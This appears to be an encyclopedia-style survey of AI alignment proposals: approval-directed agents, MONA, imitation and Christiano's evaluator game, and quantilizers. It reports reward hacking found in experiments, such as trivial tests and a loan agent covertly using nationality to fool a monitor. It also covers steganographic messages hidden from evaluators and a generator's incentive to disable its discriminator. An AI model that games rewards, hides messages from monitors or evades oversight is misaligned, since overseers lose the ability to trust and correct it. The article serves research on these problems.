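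Christiano's more ambitious answer was to make Arthur's internal reasoning approval-directed as well. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly, not because it helped to find a highly rated action. Hugh would presumably not approve of a search for messages that confuse him, so Arthur would not carry one out. Checking for approval itself takes computation, so Arthur could not check every step this way. At the lowest level, it would follow simple rules that its programmers or its training had selected because they led to approved behavior.

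Christiano thought that, on a small scale, a program could make its internal decisions by predicting which option a person would approve of. He had recently written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could instead have labeled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. One reader objected that internal approval would only move the errors in the overseer's judgment down a level. Christiano thought that probably the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent with no goal-directed behavior inside.

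Whether developers can build an approval-directed agent depends on how they build AI. In a 2014 essay, Christiano wrote that a black-box search, which tries many possible agents and keeps those that behave best, probably could not produce one. The search would give developers no control over how the agent worked inside, and an agent that earned high ratings in tests might have some other aim. Evolution similarly selected humans for having children, but they do not reliably pursue this. He also thought it unlikely that powerful AI would come from such a search. He later added a note retracting this part of the essay, because he had come to think that black-box search or gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents. His main priority was then to work out how, or to understand exactly what stood in the way.

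The retraction made the proposal relevant to modern neural networks, which developers train by gradient descent. It also made internal approval much harder to guarantee, because developers don't choose the steps of a network's reasoning. Training might produce an inner optimizer, a process inside the network with its own goal.

### Today's Hugh or tomorrow's

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski explained more clearly what the design achieves by comparing it with an earlier solution to wireheading. An agent wireheads when it tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing its task. An agent that predicts its future reward and acts to increase it has a reason to tamper. Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading because it has a known solution, which is to have the agent judge each plan by its present utility function, the rule that scores how good an outcome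 is. A plan to rewrite the function so that it always gives a high score would usually get a low score from the present one.

The solution is less helpful if the utility function measures how much a human likes the result, because the agent can then manipulate the human. Demski called this the hard problem. An approval-directed agent addresses it in a similar way, using a model of the human to rate each plan before it acts. An agent optimizing for Hugh's approval tomorrow might brainwash him tonight, but Hugh as he is today would rate that plan very low.

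The version that learns from examples achieves this only in part, as an exchange between Christiano and a reader showed. The reader thought that Arthur would show Hugh an argument that warped his values if the altered Hugh would then approve. Suppose that Arthur can either do nothing or "hack" Hugh in this way, with these ratings:

| | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from a hacked Hugh |
|---|---|---|
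| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hack Hugh | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent that wants the highest rating it can actually receive compares 0.9, for doing nothing and leaving Hugh alone, with 1, for hacking him. It hacks him. Arthur instead begins with an estimate $p$ of the chance that the Hugh who enters the ratings will be a hacked one, and uses the same estimate for both actions:

$$\text{do nothing: } 0.9(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{hack: } 0.1(1-p) + p$$

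With these numbers, Arthur hacks Hugh only if $p$ is above about 0.44. But $p$ depends on what Arthur expects itself to do, so expecting to hack Hugh could lead Arthur to do it. Christiano acknowledged this and relied more on other protections. He proposed keeping each action too small to contain an attack, and having Hugh rate each action as if it had not been taken.

Demski listed two further problems. The designers need a reason to trust the learned model of Hugh's judgment that the agent relies on, and they need a way for the agent to compete with systems that plan ahead.

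### Act-based agents

Christiano came to see approval-directed agents as one type of what he called act-based agents, which follow the user's short-term preferences about actions instead of a long-term goal. Act-based agents also include imitation learners, which do what the user would do or tell them to do, and "narrow" value learners, which work out what the user would prefer them to do next.

Christiano admitted that he could not say exactly what made a preference narrow. Someone watching a chess program might want it to castle, to keep its bishop or to win the game. They might also want the win to earn their research team respect, or to help them live a fulfilling life. Each preference is broader than the one before, and there is no obvious point at which they stop being narrow.

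Christiano argued that all act-based agents need only a rough understanding of people to rule out the worst actions. Almost any model of a user will predict that the user would not kill themselves, approve of being killed or prefer to be killed. A roughly correct model will also predict that the user wants the machine to ask questions and not to manipulate anyone, which gives people a chance to correct the model's remaining errors. However, an act-based agent has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano thought the user need not be quite as smart as the machine, provided a person could understand in a few days a decision the machine made in seconds.

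Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, doubted that a rough model of human approval would be enough. A system might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and kill its users because that action scored highest. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, and that a capable learner should notice the error. Ryan Carey suggested that the risk depends on how the agent picks its actions. Small errors in the model may be harmless if the agent samples from actions people ordinarily take, as a quantilizer does, but a search for the highest-scoring action may still find a catastrophic one that the model wrongly rates highly.

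### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it in experiments. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as disabling a sensor first and exploiting its absence later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit:

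$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for the action at step $t$, and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much that action will help later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The overseer must not base the estimate on what actually happens after the action.

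Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too easy. On a problem that required sorting a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across the experiment, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had withheld.

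The other language-model experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarized an application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in more negative terms and to use the tone of its summary to make its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent stayed at about 70 percent, roughly the best possible without using nationality.

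The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from data the DeepMind researchers released that the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 percent.

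The approval in this experiment was unrealistically good, because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task as intended. Heath instead used approval from an overseer learned from examples. The best version never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training.

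The DeepMind team also tried an overseer that had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each loan summary, then judged the summary by the result. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned. The "benefit of hindsight" that Christiano had offered Hugh is therefore risky, because an overseer who rewards good results also rewards any hidden trick that produced them.

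Farquhar and colleagues also proved a result about the human-level ceiling. Suppose the overseer's approval of an action equals the total future reward a human expert would earn after it. An agent that maximizes the MONA objective exactly will then earn at least as much reward as the expert in every situation, and may earn more, while a perfect imitator only equals the expert. The agent may earn more because it can choose a better next action than the expert would, even though the approval assumes that the expert takes over afterwards.

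MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The agent still has an incentive to make its present action look as good as possible, and the coding agent sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to every test. MONA also rules out some good strategies. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The researchers proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, which could still do only limited harm.

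In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah added that MONA offers no guarantees. Training with it does not reward long-term schemes, but an agent might acquire a long-term goal anyway and choose single actions that commit it to pursuing that goal later.

### Pride as a working example

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, tried to separate Christiano's idea from his plans for building it. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), he rejected iterated amplification and related algorithms (the "IDA" of the title) because he did not think they would ever produce very powerful AI. He still thought approval-direction might have merit, and he started from Demski's comparison.

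Byrnes's evidence comes from human pride. He imagines a man, Alex, who greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the trick repels him. Alex judges the plan by Hugh's imagined reaction before acting, as an approval-directed agent does using its model of Hugh. Byrnes attributes the feeling to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward". If he is right, approval-direction is compatible with powerful general intelligence, since people are both approval-directed and generally intelligent.

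The comparison does not solve either of Demski's problems. Byrnes estimated that a useful AI would need billions or trillions of judgments about its plans, far too many for people to make. A learned substitute would have to make them instead, and it might diverge from the real person. The substitute would also know only what the person knows. An AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider plans in terms that no living person understands, and an imagined Hugh could not judge whether those plans were good.

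A reader raised the related difficulty that, with imagined approval, nothing corrects Alex's idea of Hugh if it drifts away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for building a safe AI this way and was trying to find one or prove that none exists. He was studying how pride works in the brain and did not necessarily mean to copy it into a machine.

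## Agents that do what the user would do: mimicry proposals, 2015 to 2017

A search for the action that Hugh, the overseer, would rate highest can find one that he overrates. An agent that copied Hugh would not be trying to maximize a rating. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano called this agent a copycat. It predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. He thought the idea was more sensible than it first appears but had a serious flaw. Arbital's copy of the essay is undated, but Christiano's list of his own posts, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, places it directly before the essay of 19 September 2015 in which he tried to repair the flaw.

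### The copycat

It isn't obvious what a person would do "in the AI's situation", because a person is not a robot or a program. To address this, Christiano imagined the user operating the machine by remote control. The user still pursues their own interests but can act only through the machine's outputs, such as motor commands or text.

The user may also know things that the machine does not. Christiano thought the prediction would take care of this, because the machine predicts the user's behavior from its own sensor readings alone. If $o$ is what the machine observes and $z$ is what only the user knows, the copycat acts according to

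$$P(a\mid o)=\sum_z P(z\mid o)\,\pi_H(a\mid o,z)$$

An imitator that lacks some of the user's information averages over everything the user might have known, which can be dangerous. Suppose an operator drives a robot across a blind junction only when a colleague radios that the way is clear, which happens nine times in ten. An imitator without a radio learns to cross nine times in ten regardless. This is the best prediction it can make from what it observes, but it will sometimes cross when the way isn't clear, which the operator would never do.

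Another objection is that people may be bad at the task. Robots already did things that a person steering them by hand would find very difficult. Christiano suggested copying a person who has help from AI. One system could perform basic motions while a person chose how to combine them, and a second system could learn from recordings to do the choosing. (HCH, the idealized tree of humans who consult copies of the same arrangement, takes this idea to its limit.)

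Christiano also addressed the possible objection that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve the problems that the person is solving. He replied that the predictor could use ordinary AI methods as tools. For example, if the person is following a plan, a planning algorithm may help predict it.

The copycat's advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would in its place. Christiano valued this property because it rules out most catastrophes at once, and it is easy to see why.

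### Stacking blocks

The promise holds only for a perfect copy. Christiano expected that most realistic machines could not copy people exactly in any rich domain, even if they surpassed people in many respects. In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds in 95 percent of trials, and in the other 5 percent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

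Anyone who wanted a stack of blocks would prefer the slow robot to one that always fails. Here is how the two compare as imitators:

| Robot's behavior | Chance of doing the same as the person | KL from robot to human | KL from human to robot | How often a judge can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | infinite | 100% |

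The failing robot always does something that the person does one time in twenty, so its divergence from the person is $\ln(1/0.05) = \ln 20$, or about 3.0. The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that did so even once in a thousand trials would have an infinite divergence from the person. The person's divergence from each robot is also infinite, because the person usually does something that neither robot ever does. The judge in the last column knows how both the person and the robot behave and sees one performance, which is equally likely to be from either. With the failing robot, the judge is wrong only when shown one of the person's failures, which happens in 2.5 percent of all cases.

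The useless robot is the better imitator by every measure that distinguishes the two. Throwing away the recordings of failed trials would not help much, because failing would then also have an infinite divergence, and the robot would have no reason to prefer stacking slowly to failing.

People want this robot to do something its user never does. Christiano concluded that developers can't guarantee that an agent will do only what its user would do, and that they shouldn't want to. An imperfect imitator's behavior depends on how it approximates behavior it can't fully reproduce.

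The same difficulty arises in robotics when the imitator and the demonstrator have different bodies. In *Learning How to Do Things with Imitation*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn studied it in a model chess world and examined how the choice of metric affects the result. A knight cannot move like a queen, so a designer has to decide whether the knight should copy the queen's path or only reach the same final square.

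The most obvious remedy Christiano saw was to return to maximization. A system could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's apparent goal and then pursue it, or it could choose the actions a rater would score highest for reproducing the intended behavior. He considered the remedy sensible, but both versions bring back the search that makes maximizers dangerous, so he thought it worth trying to fix imitation directly.

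### Whether better prediction solves the problem

Michael Cohen disputed the block-stacking argument in 2019, six years before Cohen and Hutter published their fuller case for imitation. Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other material, and training a program to type what they would type. A reader listed several older posts on imitation, including Christiano's, and Cohen responded to those posts in the comments.

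Cohen did not see why an approximation of optimal sequence prediction would go wrong. An optimal predictor begins with many hypotheses about how a person behaves and gives more weight to those that predict the recordings well. This amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the human to the imitator. Cohen accepted that with too few recordings, or a bad approximation, an imitator could fail as the robot did. Otherwise, he argued, it would learn every human ability that it was capable of learning. He regarded the complaint that the robot should simply complete the task as a wish for safe AGI. Methods more capable than imitation would be better if people could establish that they were safe.

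The reply works in the setting Cohen had in mind. Any computer can produce any keystroke, so his program has no physical limitation. With enough data and a good enough model, it can copy people exactly.

It does not rescue the robot. Cohen's choice of direction is the one in which both robots have infinite divergence. To make the figures finite, suppose the robot can manage a fast stack one time in a thousand. The divergence then depends on what it does the rest of the time:

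| Fast stack | Slow stack | Failure | KL from human to robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 6.36 |
| 0.1% | 94.9% | 5% | 6.51 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 6.71 |

The robot that nearly always fails is again the closest imitator. The log-loss depends only on how likely the robot is to do what the person actually does. The person never stacks slowly, so assigning probability to slow stacks doesn't improve the robot's score.

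A program that types can have a similar handicap in its reasoning. Suppose people multiply two numbers in their heads and type only the answer, while the program can get the answer only by writing out the working. Nobody in the recordings writes out the working, so the closest the program can come to imitating them is to guess. Cohen's reply therefore holds only if the program can do whatever the people do between keystrokes. More capable programs will meet this condition more often, but the training objective does not ensure it. Christiano's complaint also isn't really a wish for AGI, because a robot that takes 10 seconds to do a 3-second job is a modest goal.

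### A game with three players

Christiano gave his own answer to the block-stacking problem in his September 2015 essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He thought that maximizing approval suited weak machines, which are unlikely to fool their users, and that imitation suited machines powerful enough to copy their users well. Neither approach might suit a practical system, which could be able to manipulate its user but not to imitate them. He proposed that the human adapt too, by doing the task in a way the machine can copy.

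Hugh and Arthur play the game with Eva, a second machine that acts as evaluator. They start with a task, such as writing an explanation of a certain quality, and play many rounds:

1. Hugh performs the task. He has to succeed, but as far as he can while succeeding, he makes his work look like Arthur's.
2. Arthur produces its own attempt. It has no information about the task and a single aim, which is to make Eva think the work is Hugh's.
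3. Eva examines the attempts and guesses who made them.

Eva only has to be a good enough learner to tell successful attempts from failures, so nobody has to write down a definition of success. Since Hugh always succeeds, Eva can then identify any failed attempt as Arthur's.

In the block-stacking case, Hugh would learn to take 10 seconds. Arthur could then match him by stacking slowly, without gaining any new ability, but a collapsed pile would distinguish it from Hugh. If both took 10 seconds every time, the divergence would be zero in both directions.

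Christiano said that the game can teach Arthur any task in the "intersection" of what Hugh and Arthur can do. A task is in the intersection if each of them can do it in a way that Eva cannot tell them apart. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, then moving is not in the intersection, even though both can move.

More exactly, the intersection can't do a task if Eva can learn to divide the ways of doing it into two sets, $H$ and $A$, such that Hugh can't learn any of the ways in $A$ and Arthur can't learn any of the ways in $H$. For moving across a room, $H$ contains walking and $A$ contains crawling. No such division exists for the blocks, because Hugh and Arthur can both stack them slowly, so slow stacking can't go in either set.

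The intersection may be much weaker than either player. Christiano planned to make up for this by bootstrapping, in which already trained systems help the human train more capable ones. He was less certain that this would work for the game than for approval-directed agents.

### Adversarial networks and apprenticeship learning

Christiano described the game as an elaboration of two existing methods. One was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two neural networks: a generator that produces imitations, for example of photographs, and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Arthur corresponds to the generator, Eva to the discriminator and Hugh to the real photographs. Unlike the photographs, Hugh can change what he does to make Arthur's job easier.

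The other method was apprenticeship learning, as Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng described it in 2004. Christiano compared it with the game in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* and found the correspondence "essentially perfect". Abbeel and Ng describe each situation $s$ by a list of measurable features $\phi(s)$, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$$

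Nobody knows the weights $w$, so their algorithm alternates between two steps. In Eva's step, it looks for weights that give the expert a higher score than every strategy the learner has tried so far. In Arthur's step, it uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy that scores well with those weights. When no weights score the expert higher, the learner's average features match the expert's, so it earns the same reward as the expert whatever the true weights are. It cannot do better than the expert, and it copies any quirk that the features measure.

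Eva has to compare the expert with all of Arthur's earlier strategies. If Eva trained only against the latest one, Arthur could return to an earlier strategy that Eva had stopped checking for, and the two could repeat this cycle forever.

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the learner could score as well as the expert whatever the weights. Christiano's game deals with learners that can't. In his example, Hugh, the human, plays a video game and sometimes collects a star, which Arthur, the machine, can't learn to do. Eva may adopt the rule that any player who collects a star is human. Arthur then trains to collect stars and may finish with very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score in another way. In Christiano's version, Hugh discovers the rule and stops collecting stars. Eva then has to find another difference, and the process repeats.

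If Eva uses a simple rule, Hugh can discover it by reading Eva's weights. If Eva is a large neural network, he may have to learn by trial and error what makes it guess "human", or Eva may have to explain its guesses. Hugh might also need AI help to behave like a machine. For example, he could tell a computer-controlled character to "move to point X" instead of steering it himself. Relying on Hugh to understand the evaluator is a practical weakness, because the evaluators that can recognize subtle failures are likely to be the hardest to understand.

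Christiano noted that imitation research already involves some meeting halfway, because researchers choose tasks their systems can do and demonstrate them in ways the systems can copy. He thought making this process explicit would help people foresee how it would change as AI improved.

### Checking an occasional decision

Playing the game for every decision would take too much human work, so after training, Arthur would carry out most of its actions without a check. Occasionally, at random or because another system flagged a possible error, Arthur would pause before carrying out an action $x$. Hugh would study the situation without seeing $x$, find out from Eva how it was likely to judge, and choose his own action $x'$. He had to choose something that he would want Arthur to do and that was hard to distinguish from Arthur's work.

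Eva would then see both actions and guess which was whose. A correct guess would give Eva a payoff of 1 and Arthur −1, and a wrong guess the reverse. Arthur always picks the action with the highest expected payoff assuming it will be checked, so its unchecked actions should be just as hard to tell from Hugh's. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) records a $50,000 grant to Christiano to study this approach, in which a system's behavior depends on what a human operator would have done if involved.

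Christiano argued that the system was safe because no player is scored on anything that happens in the outside world. Arthur's and Eva's scores depend only on the guessing, and Hugh does all the planning to accomplish the task. Because Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, Eva can attribute any catastrophic action it recognizes to Arthur, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid such actions. The system could also refuse to carry out any action that Eva classified as probably Arthur's.

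In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen wrote that the game seemed to combine the worst of approval-direction and imitation, or at least to be no better than imitation. This criticism is fair for tasks on which Hugh's and Arthur's abilities barely overlap, but not for block stacking, where the game produces a stack and plain imitation produces a collapsed pile.

Cohen also worried that the generator would have an incentive to take over the world and shut off the discriminator. He then withdrew most of this objection because, in the GANs of the time, the discriminator affected the generator only through updates to its parameters, and the generator did not represent the possibility that events in the world could affect the discriminator. He thought the incentive might return in future systems. Arthur is closer to such a system than a GAN is, because it chooses real actions to win a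 payoff. The design reduces the danger by limiting the payoff to the present round and pausing the machine until the round is over. Arthur would gain little by interfering if it pursued only this payoff, but training might not produce an Arthur that does.

### Differences the evaluator cannot detect

An evaluator can correct an imitator only for differences from human behavior that it can detect. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined this limit in *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on Arbital. If the people in the training data always solve Sudoku puzzles, an evaluator will notice when the imitator can't, because it can check the solutions. But if the people produce photos of cat drawings and the imitator produces similar photos with messages hidden in them (steganography), an evaluator that can't detect the messages will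 not discourage them.

Taylor compared this with an approach she called retrodiction, which scores the imitator by log-loss, as behavioral cloning does. An imitator that put a fixed 20-bit message in every photo would score very badly, because only about one human photo in a million would contain the same bits by chance. But log-loss would barely change if the message appeared in only one photo per thousand, and the same is true of any other rare departure from human behavior.

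With retrodiction, calculating the probability of a complicated answer may be much harder than producing a similar one. It is also hard to tell from the score how good an imitator is in absolute terms, because a bad score could mean either that the imitator is poor or that people are unpredictable. Taylor had asked how to train a system to imitate complex human outputs. Cohen replied in 2019 that supervised learning was enough, given a practical approximation of ideal reasoning, and admitted that this was a non-answer.

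Steganography also came up on LessWrong in 2016, after the writer Houshalter posted *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*. Houshalter proposed an AI that first looks for a solution with a more than 50% chance of being right, then makes it look as if a human had produced it. A second AI with more computing power tries to distinguish the first AI's solutions from those of real people. People seldom write messages that can hack a reader's mind, so Houshalter expected the second AI to notice any such attempt.

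Taylor replied with links to Christiano's game and to her own work on quantilizers, and pointed out that the first AI could still hide messages. Houshalter answered that the second AI's extra computing power should let it detect them. But encrypting a message is so much easier than detecting one that the second AI might need exponentially more power. A follow-up comment gave an example. The first AI finds the public encryption key of a man called Bob online and hides an encrypted message for him in the finest details of an image. The second AI sees only random noise, but Bob decrypts the message and finds stock tips, along with a trick that leads him to run the AI without restrictions. Houshalter considered this extremely unlikely, but agreed that it might be wise not to publish the AI's output.

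Christiano commented that the proposal was good but not new. He thought it didn't need a separate goal of solving the problem. The second AI already compares the output with successful human solutions, so the first AI can pass as human only by solving the problem too. If people have almost no chance of solving a problem, this technique won't solve it either.

GANs impressed Houshalter, who suggested that they might one day generate humanlike text and called the existing method of predicting the next character "kind of crude". Large language models later generated humanlike text using a version of that method, predicting the next token.

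### Copying only the aspects that matter

In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) proposed changing how imitation is scored, whereas meeting halfway changes what the human does. She observed that people often care about some aspects of an imitation more than others, and that copying all of them is inefficient. If the score for stacking blocks ignored time and counted only whether the stack stood up, a slow robot that succeeded 95 percent of the time would be a perfect imitator, but someone would first have to decide that time was unimportant.

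One of her methods is moment matching, which copies only certain averages of a person's behavior. For example, if a person answers questions with numbers, the imitator could learn the mean and spread of those answers and draw its own from a bell curve that matches them. But if the person answers 0 half the time and 100 the other half, the curve would have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. About 38 percent of the imitator's answers would then lie between 25 and 75, where the person never answers.

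A more elaborate version predicts a reward function that would explain the person's actions, then runs an agent that pursues this reward with some randomness. The agent would match how often the person ends up in situations with various features, without copying each movement.

Taylor also suggested adding scoring rules together. A scoring rule is "proper" if the true distribution gets the best expected score, and the sum of two proper rules is also proper. Developers could therefore add the log-loss to a proper rule that covers only the aspects they care about most. A perfect copy would still score best, but the combined score would change which mistakes an imperfect imitator makes.

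She was unsure how safe any of this was, because the imitator might be doing something dangerous wherever it does a task differently from a person. She hoped a crude model of human behavior would at least not be wrong in a harmful way, and wanted to see whether imitation based on inferred rewards could become dangerous in a realistic case.

### The cost of imitating people

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, made "robust human imitation" one of eight topics in a research agenda, and credited Christiano with a strong influence on it. They wanted a measurable objective that gives a system a higher score the better it imitates a human. A carelessly specified objective might encourage the system to perform brain surgery on the human to find out what they would have done. They suggested starting with a program that learns from a person's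 past answers to answer new questions as that person would, and asking what statistical guarantees are possible. They warned that if an adversarial evaluator could judge grammar but not content, the program would learn only to produce grammatical answers.

They also doubted that imitation could match other approaches on hard tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be considerably harder to learn than engineering itself. Christiano shared this worry, writing in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that mimicry's key problem was that imitating a person is often harder than achieving the goal by other means. He did not accept the more common objection that imitators can never exceed human ability, since the people they learn from can use AI systems themselves. In his comment on Houshalter's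 post, he said the difficulty of imitation made him more optimistic about approval-direction, even though approval-direction has weaker versions of the usual safety problems and imitation avoids them.

A participant in the 2019 thread argued that imitation can be harder than reinforcement learning because an imitator has to predict a person's irrelevant habits and errors along with their reasoning, while a reinforcement learner needs to model people only as closely as its task requires. The participant thought this might be why machines trained by reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators did. Cohen agreed that reinforcement learning is far less demanding than imitation for chess, which doesn't require a model of people. But he pointed out that an imitator has to predict people only in situations it will face, and argued that an AI capable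 of taking over the world would also need a good model of how people think.

Christiano (2016) gave some reason for optimism in *How common is imitation?*, which Arbital dates to 4 February 2016. He argued that much of machine learning consisted of imitation, although few researchers said that they worked on it. Image classifiers copy the people who label images, translation programs copy translators, and transcription programs copy transcribers. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, although a recent Go program had learned partly by copying experts.

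These examples support copycats less than they appear to. An image classifier and a human labeler both answer with a word such as "cat", so the machine can match the person's answer without matching how the person reached it. A robot stacking blocks has to copy a person's whole sequence of actions. Christiano thought imitation might stop working as developers applied it to harder tasks, and that they would then replace it or combine it with other methods. He did not expect it to become dangerous on those tasks.

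## Quantilizers: choosing among the better actions a human might take

An AI that imitates its user may learn to fail at the task if it can't match them exactly, while one that maximizes a slightly wrong score may do something disastrous. Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in November 2015. Her quantilizer uses a proxy objective to rank the actions a person might take, then picks one at random from near the top.

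MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, or settling for an action that is good enough. It gives the example of an AI asked to cure cancer. If its score counted only cancer cases, a maximizer might make people die of something else first. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this, because hardly any human doctor or scientist would.

### How a quantilizer chooses

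A quantilizer needs a proxy score $U(a)$ for each action, a base distribution $\gamma(a)$ that people trust, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. The base distribution might be the probability that a human would take each action. The quantilizer starts with the highest-scoring action and works down the ranking until the actions it has kept add up to a probability of $q$ under $\gamma$. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to $\gamma$:

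$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. At $q = 1$ the agent imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions a human might take.

A programmer with a good model of human behavior could approximate a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ by drawing a thousand actions from the model, scoring them, and picking one at random from the best hundred. This is impractical when $q$ is one in a billion. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

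### The guarantee

Let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy score leaves out. Nobody needs to know what $c$ is, but it must never be negative. The proof of Taylor's main result takes two lines:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

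By the top line, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected hidden cost rises by at most the same factor. With $q = 0.1$, a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 10 times that of the humans it draws on, and with $q = 0.01$ it is at most 100 times.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score with the same protection. Suppose an agent made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as a human would. If all the hidden cost came from that action, the agent's expected cost would be more than $1/q$ times the human's. An agent protected against every possible hidden cost therefore has to keep the probability of each action $a$ at or below $\gamma(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that limit because it gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next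 best, and so on until the probability runs out.

Carey restates the guarantee in terms of total value. If humans incur an average hidden cost of at most $k$, the quantilizer's expected value is at least its expected score minus $k/q$. An agent that gives any probability to an action humans never take has no such guarantee, because human behavior provides no evidence about that action's hidden cost.

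### A trader that might crash the market

MIRI's announcement mentions a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market whether or not this causes a crash. In an invented version with numbers, human traders usually hold their shares or trade normally, sometimes trade cleverly, and once in ten thousand decisions do something that crashes the market. A crash makes the trader a lot of money but does 1,000 units of harm that the score doesn't count.

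| Action | Score | Hidden harm | Human | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.01$ | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade normally | 3 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade cleverly | 8 | 0 | 9.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 0 |
| Crash the market | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| **Average score** | | | 2.5 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 100 |
| **Average score minus harm** | | | 2.4 | 7.1 | −1.1 | −900 |

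The quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ is nearly three times as valuable as a human trader, because it trades cleverly almost all the time. It also crashes the market ten times as often, but that is still only once in a thousand decisions. At $q = 0.01$ the crashes outweigh the profits.

The designer sees only the score, which rises from 8.1 to 8.9 as $q$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the more dangerous setting looks slightly better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general criticism that the designer can keep adjusting a parameter in a way that seems to improve performance, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. To set $q$ safely, the designer would need to estimate the harm from ordinary human behavior that the score omits because nobody managed to specify it.

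### Hidden benefits

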